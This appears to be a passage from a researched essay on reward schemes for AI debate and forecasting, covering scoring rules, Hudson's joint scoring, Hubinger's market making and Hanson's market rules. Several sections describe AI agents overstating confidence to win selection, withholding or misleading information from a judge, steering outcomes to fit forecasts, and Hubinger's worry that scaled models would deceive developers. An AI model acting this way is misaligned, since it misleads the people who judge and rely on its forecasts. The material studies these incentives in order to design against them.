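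Sempere and Lawsen also found a mistake that a developer could easily repeat. The website Good Judgment Open averaged a forecaster's daily scores over the time a question stayed open. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening within two weeks, and if it doesn't happen, the question stays open for a year in total and resolves as "no". A forecast from the first two weeks makes up the whole score if the event happens, but only 2/52 of it otherwise. A forecaster who believes the chance is 10% therefore gets the best expected score by stating 74% at the start. Questions about a drug trial could create the same problem, because a trial can end early, for instance if patients come to harm. A developer who scores forecasts repeatedly should weight each day by the longest time the question could have stayed open.

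### Right for a bad reason

The score difference rewards only the probability a debater states. A debater could get full reward by making a lucky guess, or by copying a good probability from a betting market and attaching a worthless argument.

Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, checked how often good forecasts come from good reasoning. They examined 150 attempts by AI agents to forecast 30 live questions from the betting site Polymarket, and verified errors by hand, such as overstated evidence and unsupported jumps in probability. The agents picked the right outcome about as often in attempts with errors as in attempts without. Thirty questions are too few to rule out a moderate difference, and counting right and wrong picks ignores how confident each forecast was. But a training signal based on single outcomes would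 have rewarded many of the flawed attempts.

Xu et al. (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, worry that outcome rewards could also make the reasoning worse. Training on one realised outcome may encourage a model to write reasons that explain that outcome instead of reasons that the evidence supported at the time of the forecast. They don't claim to have established that this happens.

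Chai and colleagues instead trained a model on grades for its reasoning, which another model gave without knowing the outcomes. On 126 Polymarket questions, the trained model's Brier penalty was 0.147, down from 0.162 before training, compared with 0.134 for the human benchmark. Rewarding reasoning can therefore improve forecasts, but their main comparison doesn't include the same model trained on outcomes, so it can't show which reward works better.

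### Keeping information from the opponent

The first debater no longer does best by being honest if its opponent sees its probability before stating their own. Suppose A believes 80%, B starts at 10%, and B will move halfway towards whatever A states. Under the Brier score, an honest A expects to gain 0.12, because B moves up to 45%. If A states 57% instead, it expects to gain 0.16, because B moves only to about 33% and B's expected loss of accuracy outweighs A's.

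A good argument also gives information to competitors. Sempere and Lawsen report that most forecasts on Good Judgment Open came with no explanation. Of the ten top-ranked forecasters on Metaculus, a similar site, nine commented on at most 21% of the questions they answered. One of the ten told them he had commented less over time because he realised he was better off not sharing. After a Metaculus tournament about AI progress attracted little participation in its first round, the organisers began requiring at least three comments from each participant. The $50,000 in prizes still gave competitors a reason to keep their best insights to themselves. The incentive to withhold is clear, but this evidence doesn't show how much the same people would have written under a different rule.

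Rewards for relative accuracy can also favour deception, because a debater could raise its own relative score by telling its opponent a convincing falsehood. Sempere and Lawsen describe a possible parallel on the betting site PredictIt. After a poll by an unknown organisation, Delphi Analytica, showed the musician Kid Rock ahead of Senator Debbie Stabenow in Michigan, the price of a bet on Stabenow fell from 78 cents to as low as 63 cents before recovering to 70. A political scientist suspected that the pollsters wanted to provoke journalists and perhaps profit from the price movement.

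A developer can prevent this by recording both probabilities before the debaters exchange arguments. But then a debater's arguments don't affect its reward, so training gives it no reason to argue well.

### Rewarding only the winner

Giving the whole reward to the debater with the better score encourages both debaters to exaggerate. A developer might do this because AI debate usually has a winner. Witkowski and colleagues give the example of two forecasters, one who believes an event has an 80% chance of happening and another who believes it has a 90% chance. If both are honest, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she states 95% instead, she wins whenever the event happens, which she thinks has an 80% chance.

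Competitors do this in practice. In 2017, Andrew Landgraf won a contest to forecast college basketball games. He said afterwards that he had modelled both the games and his competitors' likely entries, then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five.

In a simulation by Sempere and Lawsen, a forecaster who knew the true probability distributions competed against 30 others on five questions. Honest forecasts put her in the top three 13.46% of the time. Distorting one forecast raised this to 16.2%, and distorting two to 17.3%. With ten or more questions, distorting a single forecast helped much less. Distortion therefore helps most when few events have resolved, which is also when a developer is most impatient to pick a winner.

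Witkowski and colleagues prove that no fixed rule for choosing a winner avoids the problem. With a fixed rule and a finite number of forecasters, only a finite number of results are possible, but a forecaster can state infinitely many probabilities. Some changes to her forecast therefore won't affect whether she wins, so the rule can't always give her a strict reason to be honest.

Witkowski and colleagues solve this with a lottery. For two debaters and a score $S$ that runs from 0 to 1, debater A wins with probability

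$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\left[S(p_A,y) - S(p_B,y)\right]$$

With one minus the Brier penalty as the score, the debater at 80% in the drug example has an 88.5% chance of winning if the drug fails and an 18.5% chance if it succeeds. Its chance of winning now behaves like a proper score, so it again does best by reporting the probability it believes. The less accurate debater sometimes wins, but a developer can reduce this noise by holding a separate lottery for each of many independent events and choosing the debater that wins most often. The chance of choosing the more accurate debater approaches certainty as the number of events grows. The logarithmic score won't work in this lottery because it has no lower limit.

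A developer who trains with honest score differences could bring the problem back by running many copies of a model and keeping only the top scorer, because this favours copies that took large risks and were lucky. The score difference, the prize and the lottery all base the reward on the number alone, regardless of the argument.

### Rewarding a better-informed judge

To reward the argument as well, a developer can measure what it does to the judge's forecast. Srinivasan, Karger and colleagues (2025), in *Tell Me Why*, design such a scheme for human experts. Each expert in turn gives a supervisor a probability and the reasons for it, and the supervisor then states a new probability. If $j_0$ and $j_1$ are the supervisor's probabilities before and after the expert reports, the expert eventually receives

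$$S_{\log}(j_1, y) - S_{\log}(j_0, y)$$

The supervisor receives an ordinary score for accuracy. If a debater's argument raises the judge's probability that the drug will fail from 20% to 45%, the debater gets 0.81 if the drug fails and −0.37 if it succeeds. A debater that correctly predicts failure but doesn't change the judge's probability gets 0.

The debaters' reasons matter because experts often rely on the same evidence. Suppose the judge puts the odds of failure at 1 to 4, and two debaters each report evidence that should triple those odds. If the evidence is independent, the odds become 9 to 4, or 69%. If both debaters read the same small study, the odds should be only 3 to 4, or 43%. The judge can't tell which case applies from the debaters' probabilities alone, but may be able to from their reasons.

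An expert still has little incentive to give reasons, since a supervisor who trusts a bare number will change its forecast just as much without them. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore require the supervisor to commit in advance to ignoring any report without reasons. They prove that truthfully reporting both beliefs and reasons is then an equilibrium, meaning that no expert can expect to gain by being the only one to do otherwise. The commitment is hard for a person to keep, because ignoring a bare number from a reliable expert makes the supervisor's own forecast worse. A developer could enforce it in software by withholding reports without reasons from the judge.

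Their proof assumes a supervisor who draws the correct conclusion from each report. Real judges don't always do so, and a debater trained against a judge will learn how he responds. If he moves only halfway towards the probability he hears argued for, a debater that wants to move him from 20% to 50% should argue for 80%. The judge would end up with the right probability after reading an exaggerated argument.

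This scheme rewards any argument that moves the judge toward the actual outcome, whether or not the argument is sound. A debater that has good technical reasons to believe the drug will fail might find that a misleading story about the company's finances persuades the judge faster, and it would receive the same 0.81 if the drug failed. Unlike rewarding the verdict, this scheme lowers a debater's average reward when it misleads the judge about the probability, so the debater has no reason to persuade him of something it believes to be false. But it may still use bad arguments for conclusions it believes to be true.

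A debater could also earn much of its reward for the position it takes rather than the reasons it gives. When Elasky and colleagues had a critic help a weaker judge with code and logic problems, most of the improvement in the judge's verdicts came from the critic's opening stance, and later rebuttals made the verdicts neither better nor worse. If forecasting debates work the same way, a debater rewarded for each change in the judge's forecast would earn most of its reward in its first turn and learn little about answering objections.

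### Mixing the verdict with the outcome

A developer may want to keep the judge's verdict as part of the reward, because it arrives at once and depends on the argument. Let $V$ be 1 if the judge prefers the debater and 0 if he doesn't, and let $w$ be the weight on the later outcome. The total reward is

$$(1-w)V + w\,S(p,y)$$

If the judge tends to prefer the more confident debater, a debater can gain by overstating its probability. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, prove a general version of this for AI agents whose stated confidence determines which of them a system listens to. If an agent can win selection by overstating its belief by $d$, and selection is worth $b$, it gains whenever

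$$b > \eta d^2$$

where $\eta$ is the weight on the Brier score. Selection brings its whole benefit at once, while a small exaggeration costs almost nothing. Applied to a debate with 90% of the weight on the outcome, the formula says that a debater gains by overstating its belief by up to 33 points if that turns a loss into a win. With equal weights, any exaggeration short of 100 points is worthwhile.

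Zhou and colleagues tested whether language models respond to this incentive. They fixed each agent's answer and initial confidence, then asked it to restate its confidence under different rewards, with only the top agents selected. When selection was the only reward, agents raised their stated confidence by 0.218 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with a neutral request to restate it. Adding a Brier score reduced the increase to 0.070, but 51.6% of the agents that could pass the cutoff by exaggerating still did so. The researchers only described the rewards to the agents, so training on them might produce more exaggeration or less.

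Zhou and colleagues remove the incentive by subtracting the value of being selected from the agent's reward. In a debate, that would cancel the reward for winning the verdict, which the developer wants to keep. A simpler change is to hide the stated probabilities from the judge. The verdict then can't depend on the number, so the debater has no reason to distort it. The debater could still express far more certainty in its argument than in the hidden number, but the developer could compare the two and look for debaters that do this often.

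Combining the judge's verdict with the outcome rewards both the argument and the forecast, though a persuasive debater with a lucky guess earns both parts of the reward. A finding by Kenton and colleagues gives some reason to keep the judge anyway. The gap between the reward on training problems and on new problems was much larger when they trained on the answer key than when they trained on a judge's opinion. A model trained only on a limited set of resolved events might similarly learn things about those events that don't help with new ones. But training on the answer key gave the highest peak accuracy in that study, despite the larger gap.

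### When a forecast changes the outcome

All these schemes assume that the debaters' predictions don't affect what happens. But if a well-known AI system publicly gave the drug an 80% chance of failing, patients might leave the trial and make it fail. A prediction that affects what it predicts is called performative. Inflation forecasts change what people buy, and crime forecasts change where police patrol.

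A proper scoring rule doesn't guarantee honesty when a forecast can affect the outcome, because a forecaster can get better scores by making the world easier to predict. An honest forecaster expects a logarithmic score of −0.69 on an event with a 50% chance, but −0.20 on one with a 95% chance. If its forecast can raise the chance from 50% to 95%, it has a reason to do so. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) models this by making the true probability depend on the stated one. In this model, strictly proper rules can reward manipulation, but Chan constructs a simple class of rules that discourages it.

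*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. One type of patient has a 90% risk without extra care and a 20% risk with it. No forecast for these patients can be right, because a forecast of 90% prompts the extra care that lowers the risk to 20%. With a forecast of 20%, doctors don't give extra care and the risk stays at 90%. The most accurate forecast, which gets the system its best score, is exactly 70%. That is just low enough to prevent extra care, so these patients have a 90% risk of death instead of 20%.

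The doctors could instead ask for two forecasts, one for each decision they might make. An honest system would forecast a 90% risk without extra care and a 20% risk with it, and the doctors would give the care. But they can check only the forecast for the decision they make. If the system claims that extra care would raise the risk to 95%, the doctors withhold it and never discover the lie. Its expected logarithmic score is then −0.33, compared with −0.50 if it had been honest, because an outcome with a 90% risk is easier to predict than one with a 20% risk. Othman and Sandholm showed in 2010 that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can make a single forecaster honest if the decision-maker always chooses the option that looks best.

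### Hudson's result

Hudson shows that two or more forecasters can solve the problem if they compete under the score-difference rule. The decision-maker also has to believe the most favorable forecast for each possible action, and then take the action that looks best overall.

In the hospital, suppose both systems claim that the risk with extra care is 95%. Either one can gain by switching to the true figure, 20%. The doctors then believe the more favourable forecast and give extra care, and the honest system expects to beat the other by 1.91. A system that falsely promises good results from a bad treatment can be beaten in a similar way, because the doctors choose that treatment and an honest opponent scores better on the outcome. Once both systems tell the truth about the chosen action, the difference between their scores is zero. It would also be zero for any other action they both described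 truthfully, so neither system gains by steering the doctors.

Hudson proves that in any equilibrium, the decision-maker takes the action he would have chosen with full knowledge, and both forecasts for that action are honest. Forecasts for the other actions may be wrong, although no forecaster gains by lying about them. Hudson also proves that among rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum rules of this kind can provide the incentive. A developer is therefore unlikely to create that incentive by accident.

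The most important assumption is that all the forecasters know the true probabilities. But AI debate is useful mainly when the debaters know different things. In the drug example, the debater whose estimate is 80% expects to gain 1.36 if the trial goes ahead and nothing if the company cancels it, so it has a reason to argue for the trial. Its opponent, equally confident in its own estimate of 10%, expects to gain 1.15 from the trial and would also argue for it. Both might recommend a trial that is bad for patients, because running it would settle their bet.

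The result also covers only influence through the decision-maker's choice of action. Once two debaters have recorded different forecasts, each gains by making its own come true. The debater at 80% would be 3.58 better off if the drug failed than if it succeeded. Its opponent has an equal interest in success, but their efforts to influence the trial may not cancel out. Keeping the forecasts secret until the outcome is known limits this danger during training, but nobody can use a secret forecast to make a decision. Hudson warns that a model trained only on past events might still start influencing events once people act on its forecasts.

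Forecasts about particular actions can still leave room for manipulation if the actions are described vaguely. In Hudson's example, a diner asks about restaurants without saying what he would order, and a forecaster can push him towards a cheap dish by predicting that he won't enjoy his meal. More detailed options reduce this problem but require more forecasts. Hudson shows that a decision-maker can search a large set of options by repeatedly dividing it in half and asking which half leads to the better result, so a thousand options need only about ten comparisons.

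### The experiments and the objections

Hudson tested the idea in a small simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes. A randomly generated neural network determined the true probabilities, and a simulated user usually chose the action that looked best according to the forecasts. Hudson deliberately let the training process account for how forecasts changed the user's choice, which made manipulation easy to learn.

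Without competition, the forecaster learned to steer the user towards certain actions. It became more accurate about those actions but less accurate about actions in general, and the user's results stopped improving early. Forecasters trained on score differences kept getting more accurate, and the user's results kept improving. This happened both when a model competed against an identical copy of itself and when Hudson randomly switched off parts of the network to produce two slightly different forecasts.

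In a second experiment, Hudson began with a forecaster that had already learned to manipulate. Competition between slightly different forecasts stopped the manipulation faster than training in which forecasts couldn't affect the user. Hudson suspects the small disagreements helped because the more accurate version gained if the user chose the action the other had forecast wrongly. Competition therefore worked despite some disagreement, but the two versions were still nearly the same model. The forecasters also didn't write any arguments, so the result provides little evidence about debaters that can persuade people in words.

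Commenters on an early account of the proposal asked why a decision-maker needs Hudson's zero-sum rule if he already has two forecasters with the same information. He could ask one to recommend an action and reward it for how well things turn out, then ask the other to forecast the result and give it an ordinary proper score. Both would stay honest even if they knew different things. Supporters of the rule replied that the decision-maker would then have to put a value on the outcome, and a system trained to maximise that value might exploit whatever he forgot to include. Under the zero-sum rule, he only has to say which forecast he prefers.

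The critics answered that choosing between forecasts may be harder than judging the one outcome that happened. A full forecast of what might follow from a decision is enormous, and a system could learn to make a bad one look attractive. This objection seems strong for complicated decisions, but it matters much less for the drug trial, where the forecast is a single number. The critics did accept that the zero-sum rule works for a wider range of preferences, including those of someone who cares about more than the average result.

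### What researchers have trained so far

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that trains debaters on later outcomes, at least in preprints, where such work would normally appear first. The closest experiments do only part of this. Kenton and colleagues trained debaters, but on mathematics problems with known answers. *AlphaBet* (2026) trains agents on forecasting questions that have already resolved, using the Brier score and a small reward for correct formatting, but the agents don't debate.

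*Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) trains models to criticise what other models say so that those models move towards the correct answer. It starts from an earlier theoretical result that, in a simple model of debate, exchanging opinions doesn't make the correct answer more likely on average. Training the models' criticism on the truth is meant to make debate favour the correct answer.

The reward in *Beyond Solo and Consistency* (2026) most resembles rewarding a debater for improving a judge's forecast. A controller decides whether one model should see another's answer. The controller gains two units if seeing it turns a wrong answer into a right one, loses two if it turns a right answer into a wrong one, and loses a little if the answer stays wrong. The same scheme would work for forecasts if the reward depended on the change in the judge's score, but the reward couldn't be calculated until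 the outcome of each event was known.

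## Market making: payment for predicting a changed mind

A reward based on the drug trial can't arrive before November. Market making avoids this delay by rewarding models for predicting or changing the judge's belief. *AI safety via market making* (Hubinger, 2020) proposed it as a variant of debate.

### The predictor and the adversary

For a yes-or-no question, such as whether the drug will fail, the procedure has five steps:

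1. The predictor estimates the probability that the judge will state at the end.
2. The adversary writes an argument meant to move the predictor's next estimate as far as possible, in either direction.
3. The predictor reads the argument and gives a new estimate.
4. The models repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing or they reach a limit on rounds.
5. The judge reads all the arguments and states his own probability.

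The developer uses the results to train both models, then discards the adversary. The predictor should eventually learn to predict immediately what the judge would conclude after hearing everything relevant.

Let $p_t$ be the predictor's estimate after $t$ arguments and $p^*$ the judge's final probability. The two losses, where lower is better, are

$$L_{\text{predictor},t} = -p^*\log p_t - (1-p^*)\log(1-p_t)$$

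$$L_{\text{adversary},t} = -|p_{t+1}-p_t|$$

The first is the negative logarithmic score, with the judge's belief in place of the outcome. Under the second, the adversary's reward equals the distance the estimate moves. Suppose the judge's belief is 45% after three arguments about the drug.

| Estimate before | Adversary's argument | Estimate after | Predictor's loss on the first estimate | Adversary's reward |
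|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | The small trials chose their patients badly | 55% | 0.85 | 0.35 |
| 55% | The drug also worked in the few patients who were typical | 40% | 0.71 | 0.15 |
| 40% | Those few patients took a higher dose | 45% | 0.69 | 0.05 |

The name comes from an analogy with betting. Suppose a share costs 20 cents and pays a dollar if an event happens, and a trader can act to raise the event's probability to 55%. Each dollar she spends on shares then returns $2.75 on average. The further she can move the probability from the price, the more she can make, so a price that has stopped moving suggests that nobody has a profitable action left. In Hubinger's protocol, the actions are arguments, and an estimate that has settled should already reflect any argument the adversary could still make.

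Hubinger sees this as an advantage over debate, which shows the judge only the best arguments for two positions. For an open question, the predictor gives a probability to every answer the judge might write. The adversary's reward is then the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new probabilities $q$ from the old ones $p$:

$$D(q\,\|\,p) = \sum_i q_i \log\frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

This is the improvement in logarithmic score that someone who believes $q$ expects from replacing $p$ with it.

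### A settled estimate can be wrong

The protocol scores predictions against the judge's belief, and nobody compares that belief with the trial's result. If the judge settles on a 45% chance of failure, a predictor whose own estimate is 70% gets a lower loss by outputting 45% (0.69) than by outputting 70% (0.82), even if the drug then fails in November.

Hubinger accepts that a judge might find false arguments more convincing than true ones even after hearing all of them. Readers of the proposal pointed out that a belief can also be stable for bad reasons. For example, the adversary's first message might persuade the judge to ignore everything that follows, and the judge would then never change his mind.

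Some beliefs take too long to settle. One reader imagined asking an educated person in 1690 whether liberal democracy was a good idea, a question people still argue about. If training stops after a fixed number of rounds, the predictor learns to predict what the judge thinks at that point. Hubinger would stop only when the estimates settle. He conceded that nobody knows what the predictor would do with a question that takes longer to settle than any in training.

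His main defence against lies is cross-examination, in which the adversary can question a saved copy of itself from an earlier round. Suppose the adversary invented the claim about badly chosen patients. Exposing the lie would move the predictor's estimate from 55% back to 20% and earn the adversary 0.35. But telling the lie also earned it 0.35, so lying stops being rewarded only when the predictor has learned to expect the exposure and no longer changes its estimate in response to the lie.

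### Buying truth from a liar

Hubinger's protocol resembles an older proposal by Katja Grace, "How to buy a truth from a liar", to pay someone you don't trust whenever their information changes your mind. Paul Christiano decided the scheme wouldn't work, because the liar could earn more by handing over the information in small pieces.

In the drug example, the adversary earns 0.55 by presenting the three arguments one at a time. Presenting them together would move the estimate straight from 20% to 45% and earn only 0.25. A liar can also gain by splitting evidence on a single point. If the liar divides it into 100 independent parts of equal weight, each part moves the listener about a tenth as far as the whole would, so the total payment is roughly ten times as large.

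Christiano had also considered paying people according to a judge's opinion. In a post written in 2014, *Of arguments and wagers* (Christiano, 2020), he imagines a judge too busy to hear every argument. She asks both sides to bet on which of them she would agree with, and hears them out only if both accept.

Hubinger addresses the splitting problem by requiring myopia, meaning that each model cares only about its reward for the current step. A myopic adversary would reveal at once everything that pushes the estimate in its chosen direction, but would still hold back evidence that pushes the other way. In the example, the adversary earns 0.35 for giving only the argument about patient selection and 0.25 if it adds the other two.

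Hubinger regarded the requirement as an advantage. A debater has to plan ahead within a debate, so a developer who wants to stop it planning beyond the debate must find out how far ahead it looks. With market making, the developer only has to detect whether the model plans ahead at all, which Hubinger expected to be easier. He proposed having the judge, with the predictor's help, estimate the probability that each model is looking ahead, and adding that estimate to the model's loss. He acknowledged that nobody knew whether such a check would work. He guessed that without one, scaling up the methods of 2020 would produce a model that tried to deceive its developers.

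### How much the judge has to check

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, objected that market making can answer fewer questions than debate. His example is adding up a long list when the judge can only add two numbers at a time. If the list has 1,024 numbers, one debater states the total and the sum of each half. The other says which half is wrong, and they repeat the process with that half. After about ten rounds they reach a sum the judge can check. In market making, the judge has to work out the answer himself from arguments he has no reason to trust, so he needs about a thousand additions.

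Shah described the difference in terms of computational complexity. Debate corresponds to the class PSPACE, which contains the problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. Market making corresponds to NP, which contains the problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Most computer scientists believe PSPACE is much larger than NP.

Hubinger replied that the adversary could cite the predictor's own answers. Suppose the judge accepts only two kinds of argument about the sum of a list. If the list has one number, the adversary can argue that the sum is that number. If the list is longer, the adversary can add the predictor's answers for its two halves. When the predictor is right about all shorter lists, the adversary can correct any mistake about the full list in one step, and it will do so because that moves the estimate. The predictor should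 therefore learn the right sums for single numbers, then for longer lists, up to any length. Hubinger argued that the same reasoning extends to every problem a computer can solve.

The reply works for addition because half a list is always simpler than the whole list. Shah doubted that most questions split into simpler ones so easily. The adversary could support "8 − 5 = 2" by citing the predictor's answer that 2 + 5 = 8, and support that by citing its answer that 8 − 5 = 2. In a debate, a debater could point out such a short circle, because the judge sees the whole chain of reasoning. Another participant thought that correct answers would tend to spread from simple cases to harder ones during training, but agreed that this was less plausible for questions with no obvious simpler cases. The drug trial seems to be one of those, because nobody can work out whether the trial will fail by asking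 about half of it.

Shah also doubted that the estimates would settle on the truth, and used coin tosses to explain why. Suppose 600 of 1,000 coins show heads. Both models can see all the coins, but the judge sees only those the adversary shows him. He counts each of the others as half a head, so his estimate starts at 500. If the adversary has time to show him only 20 coins and picks them at random, he will finish at about 502. The predictor therefore does best to say about 502, even though it can see that the answer is 600. Each new coin also moves the predictor's estimate by about half a head, so the adversary keeps earning rewards and the estimate never quite settles.

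If the adversary has time to show every coin, the predictor could give the true count from the start, but then the adversary would get no reward. It would do better to show a random coin on some turns and nothing on others, so that the predictor couldn't tell what the judge would see. Hubinger answered that a properly myopic adversary would not do this, because it would take the predictor's current estimate as given and ignore how its own behavior had shaped that estimate. Shah still doubted that training would lead to the truth. He thought debate was safer in this respect, because it is a zero-sum game and self-play should converge to its equilibrium.

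### A test without training

Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *From Competition to Coordination*, tested a simplified version by prompting existing models. One copy of a model gave an answer, a reason and a number between 0 and 1. A second copy wrote a one-sentence argument to move the number as far as possible, and the first copy then answered again. This repeated until the first copy had given ten answers or its last three numbers were within 0.2 of one another. The researchers then compared the accuracy of the first and last answers.

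They ran this with 16 models from the GPT, Qwen and Llama families, on five sets of questions with known answers. TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions, Scruples everyday moral dilemmas, and CommonsenseQA 2.0 general knowledge. The other two are the commonsense and justice parts of ETHICS, a collection of moral judgments. The table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Family | TruthfulQA | Scruples | CommonsenseQA 2.0 | ETHICS, commonsense | ETHICS, justice |
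|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT (5 models) | +2.74 | +1.19 | +0.99 | +1.77 | −1.00 |
| Qwen (7 models) | +6.08 | +6.05 | +6.67 | +6.05 | +9.99 |
| Llama (4 models) | +5.00 | +1.14 | +0.89 | +0.66 | −0.86 |

The averages hide large differences between models. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen model gained between 11 and 18 points on every set, and the 14-billion one gained 20 on justice. The open model gpt-oss-120b lost accuracy on four of the five sets, including 3.3 points on Scruples. Accuracy fell in 22 of the 80 combinations of model and question set. Gho and colleagues suggest that medium-sized models benefit most, because small ones can't use the arguments and large ones have less to gain. Exceptions include the largest Llama model, which gained 17 points on TruthfulQA.

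These gains are weak evidence about Hubinger's proposal. Nobody trained the models, so neither loss affected them. There was also no separate judge, and the first copy estimated the answer itself instead of someone else's final belief. The comparison doesn't include a model that reconsiders its answer without an opponent, so some of the gain may come from the extra attempts. The stopping rule was loose too, since estimates of 0.45, 0.55 and 0.65 would count as settled even though the answer had changed from no to yes.

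Gho and colleagues acknowledge that they used the same model in both roles, asked only yes-or-no questions and did not test an adversary that set out to deceive. They told their adversary not to make up information. They claim that market making was up to 8% more accurate than debate, but they don't give the results behind this figure, and they say in their conclusion that debate sometimes produced larger gains.

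### Hanson's rule: payment for improving the forecast

A developer who is willing to wait for the event can keep the sequence of estimates and change what earns the reward. Robin Hanson, the advocate of betting markets in science, devised the logarithmic market scoring rule for this purpose. Traders arrive one at a time, and each may replace the current probability with a new one. As Hossain, Andrade and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence Markets*, set it out, trader $t$ eventually receives

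$$\beta\log q_t - \beta\log q_{t-1}$$

where $q_t$ is the probability the trader gave to the outcome that occurred, $q_{t-1}$ is the previous trader's, and $\beta$ sets the size of the stakes. Each trader earns the improvement he makes in the logarithmic score, and pays if he makes it worse. The rule differs from a score-difference reward between two debaters because each trader sees the forecast he has to beat. He can't change the previous trader's score, so if he trades only once he does best to state the probability he believes.

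The table applies both schemes to the drug example, with $\beta$ equal to 1.

| Change in the estimate | Hubinger's adversary earns | Hanson's trader earns if the drug fails | Hanson's trader earns if it succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% to 55% | 0.35 | 1.01 | −0.58 |
| 55% to 40% | 0.15 | −0.32 | 0.29 |
| 40% to 45% | 0.05 | 0.12 | −0.09 |
| Total | 0.55 | 0.81 | −0.37 |

Hubinger's adversary earns something every time it moves the estimate, whichever way the trial goes. Hanson's rule rewards only movement towards the actual outcome. Splitting a move into small pieces also no longer changes the total reward. A trader who goes from 20% to 55%, back to 40% and then to 45% earns the same as one who goes straight from 20% to 45%, because the intermediate scores cancel.

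The same cancellation limits how much the market's operator can lose. If the opening forecast treats $n$ outcomes as equally likely, the operator can lose at most $\beta\log n$. For a yes-or-no question with $\beta$ set at $100, the limit is about $69.

A trader who can trade more than once has a reason to mislead other people first. Suppose he believes the drug has an 80% chance of failing and finds the market at 20%. If he moves it straight to 80%, he expects to earn 0.83. He could instead lower it to 10%, wait for a second trader to take this as evidence that the drug is less likely to fail and lower it to 5%, and then raise it to 80%. He would then expect to earn 1.38, with the extra 0.54 coming from the trader he fooled. A developer could let each debater trade only once, but debate requires the two sides to answer each other.

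Real markets usually sell shares, and an automated market maker, a program that always offers to trade at a price set by a formula, can produce the same payments. Each share pays $1 if its outcome happens. If traders have bought $s_i$ shares in each outcome $i$, the total they have paid changes in step with

$$C = \beta\log\sum_i e^{s_i/\beta}$$

and the price of a share in outcome $i$ is

$$\pi_i = \frac{e^{s_i/\beta}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/\beta}}$$

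With $\beta$ at $100 and no shares sold, a share in failure costs 50 cents. A trader who wants to raise the price to 70 cents must buy about 85 shares for a total of $51. If the drug fails, he makes a profit of $34, and otherwise he loses the $51. Hanson's rule gives the same amounts for moving a forecast from 50% to 70%.

Hubinger's predictor could learn from events with only a small change to its loss, replacing the judge's belief $p^*$ with the outcome, 1 or 0. The loss would then be an ordinary logarithmic score, and the developer could reward the adversary for improving that score, much as Srinivasan and colleagues reward an expert for improving a supervisor's forecast. The predictor would report 70% if it estimated 70%. But the developer would have to wait until November to train it, and could use only questions that some event will settle.

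### Paying for the evidence too

Hanson's traders have no reason to explain themselves. A price of 45 cents gives the market's forecast but none of the arguments for it. Hossain and colleagues therefore change the rule to pay traders for submitting evidence. They let $\beta$ fall as the total quality of the evidence, $R$, increases:

$$\beta(R_t)\log q_t - \beta(R_{t-1})\log q_{t-1}$$

The logarithm of a probability is negative, so a smaller $\beta$ makes the trader's own term less negative. The expected payment to a trader who believes $q_t$ is the sum of two parts:

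$$\beta(R_{t-1})\,D(q_t\,\|\,q_{t-1}) + \left[\beta(R_{t-1})-\beta(R_t)\right]H(q_t)$$

The first part rewards improving the forecast. The second rewards evidence in proportion to the entropy $H$, a measure of uncertainty that is highest when all outcomes are equally likely and zero when one is certain.

Suppose the market stands at 20% and a trader submits evidence that lowers $\beta$ from $100 to $90. If she leaves the forecast alone, she gets $16.09 if the drug fails and $2.23 if it succeeds, so she makes money either way. If she believes the probability is 70% and moves the forecast to match, she expects about $58 for the forecast and $6 for the evidence. The same evidence would earn her less if the forecast were already close to 0% or 100%.

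Hossain and colleagues prove that, when an outside event settles the market, a trader does best to state her true belief and submit all her evidence. The operator's loss has the same limit as before, with $\beta$ at its starting value. The proof assumes that traders already have their evidence and don't need to gather it. It also assumes that they can withhold evidence but not forge it, and that there is a reliable measure of quality that never falls when someone adds evidence.

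The quality measure is the weakest of these assumptions. For markets settled by an event, Hossain and colleagues suggest measuring quality as the divergence between an AI judge's probabilities before and after it reads the new evidence. The same formula rewards Hubinger's adversary for changing the predictor's mind about an open question. A misleading argument that changed the AI judge's probabilities would therefore count as good evidence, although the trader who submitted it could not change who wins the main bet.

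It also seems to bring back the problem with Grace's scheme. Suppose the three arguments about the drug move the AI judge from 20% to 55%, then to 40%, then to 45%. Their total measured quality is 0.35 if they are submitted separately, but only 0.16 if a trader submits them together. A trader who could make several submissions would gain by splitting up the arguments.

Hossain and colleagues prove that the share version gives the same incentives to a trader who doesn't mind risk, but in that version evidence can also move the price without a trade. After the purchase that raised the price of failure from 50 to 70 cents, evidence that lowered $\beta$ from $100 to $90 would raise the price again, to about 72 cents. The price would rise even if the evidence suggested that the drug works, and it would stay wrong until somebody traded.

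Checking evidence takes time, so the paper also describes a way to trade without waiting for the check. The program charges each trader the most that the order could cost, then refunds the difference after the check. The paper proves that everyone ends up paying the same as if each check had been instant.

### Letting the evidence decide

An evidence market can also settle without an outside event. Hossain and colleagues consider questions such as which of two AI models is better at a task. Traders submit test questions with answers, and the market closes when it has collected a set number, $K$. Each model's score $\theta_i$ is the share of the questions it answers correctly. A lottery then picks the winner, with model $i$'s chance proportional to $e^{\theta_i/\tau}$. The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly the lottery favours the higher score.

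The lottery limits what a trader can gain by hiding evidence. If she has $m$ of the $K$ questions, withholding some of them changes her own probabilities for the possible winners by at most $m/(\tau K)$ in total. The operator can therefore make the gain from withholding as small as they like by raising the temperature $\tau$.

Raising the temperature enough to limit a trader's influence makes the result nearly random. Suppose that one model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly and the other answers 50, and that one trader supplied ten of the questions. At a temperature of 0.1, the better model wins 88% of the time, but the theorem only limits the trader's effect on each model's chance of winning to 50 percentage points. At a temperature of 2, that limit falls to 2.5 points, but the better model wins only 52.5% of the time.

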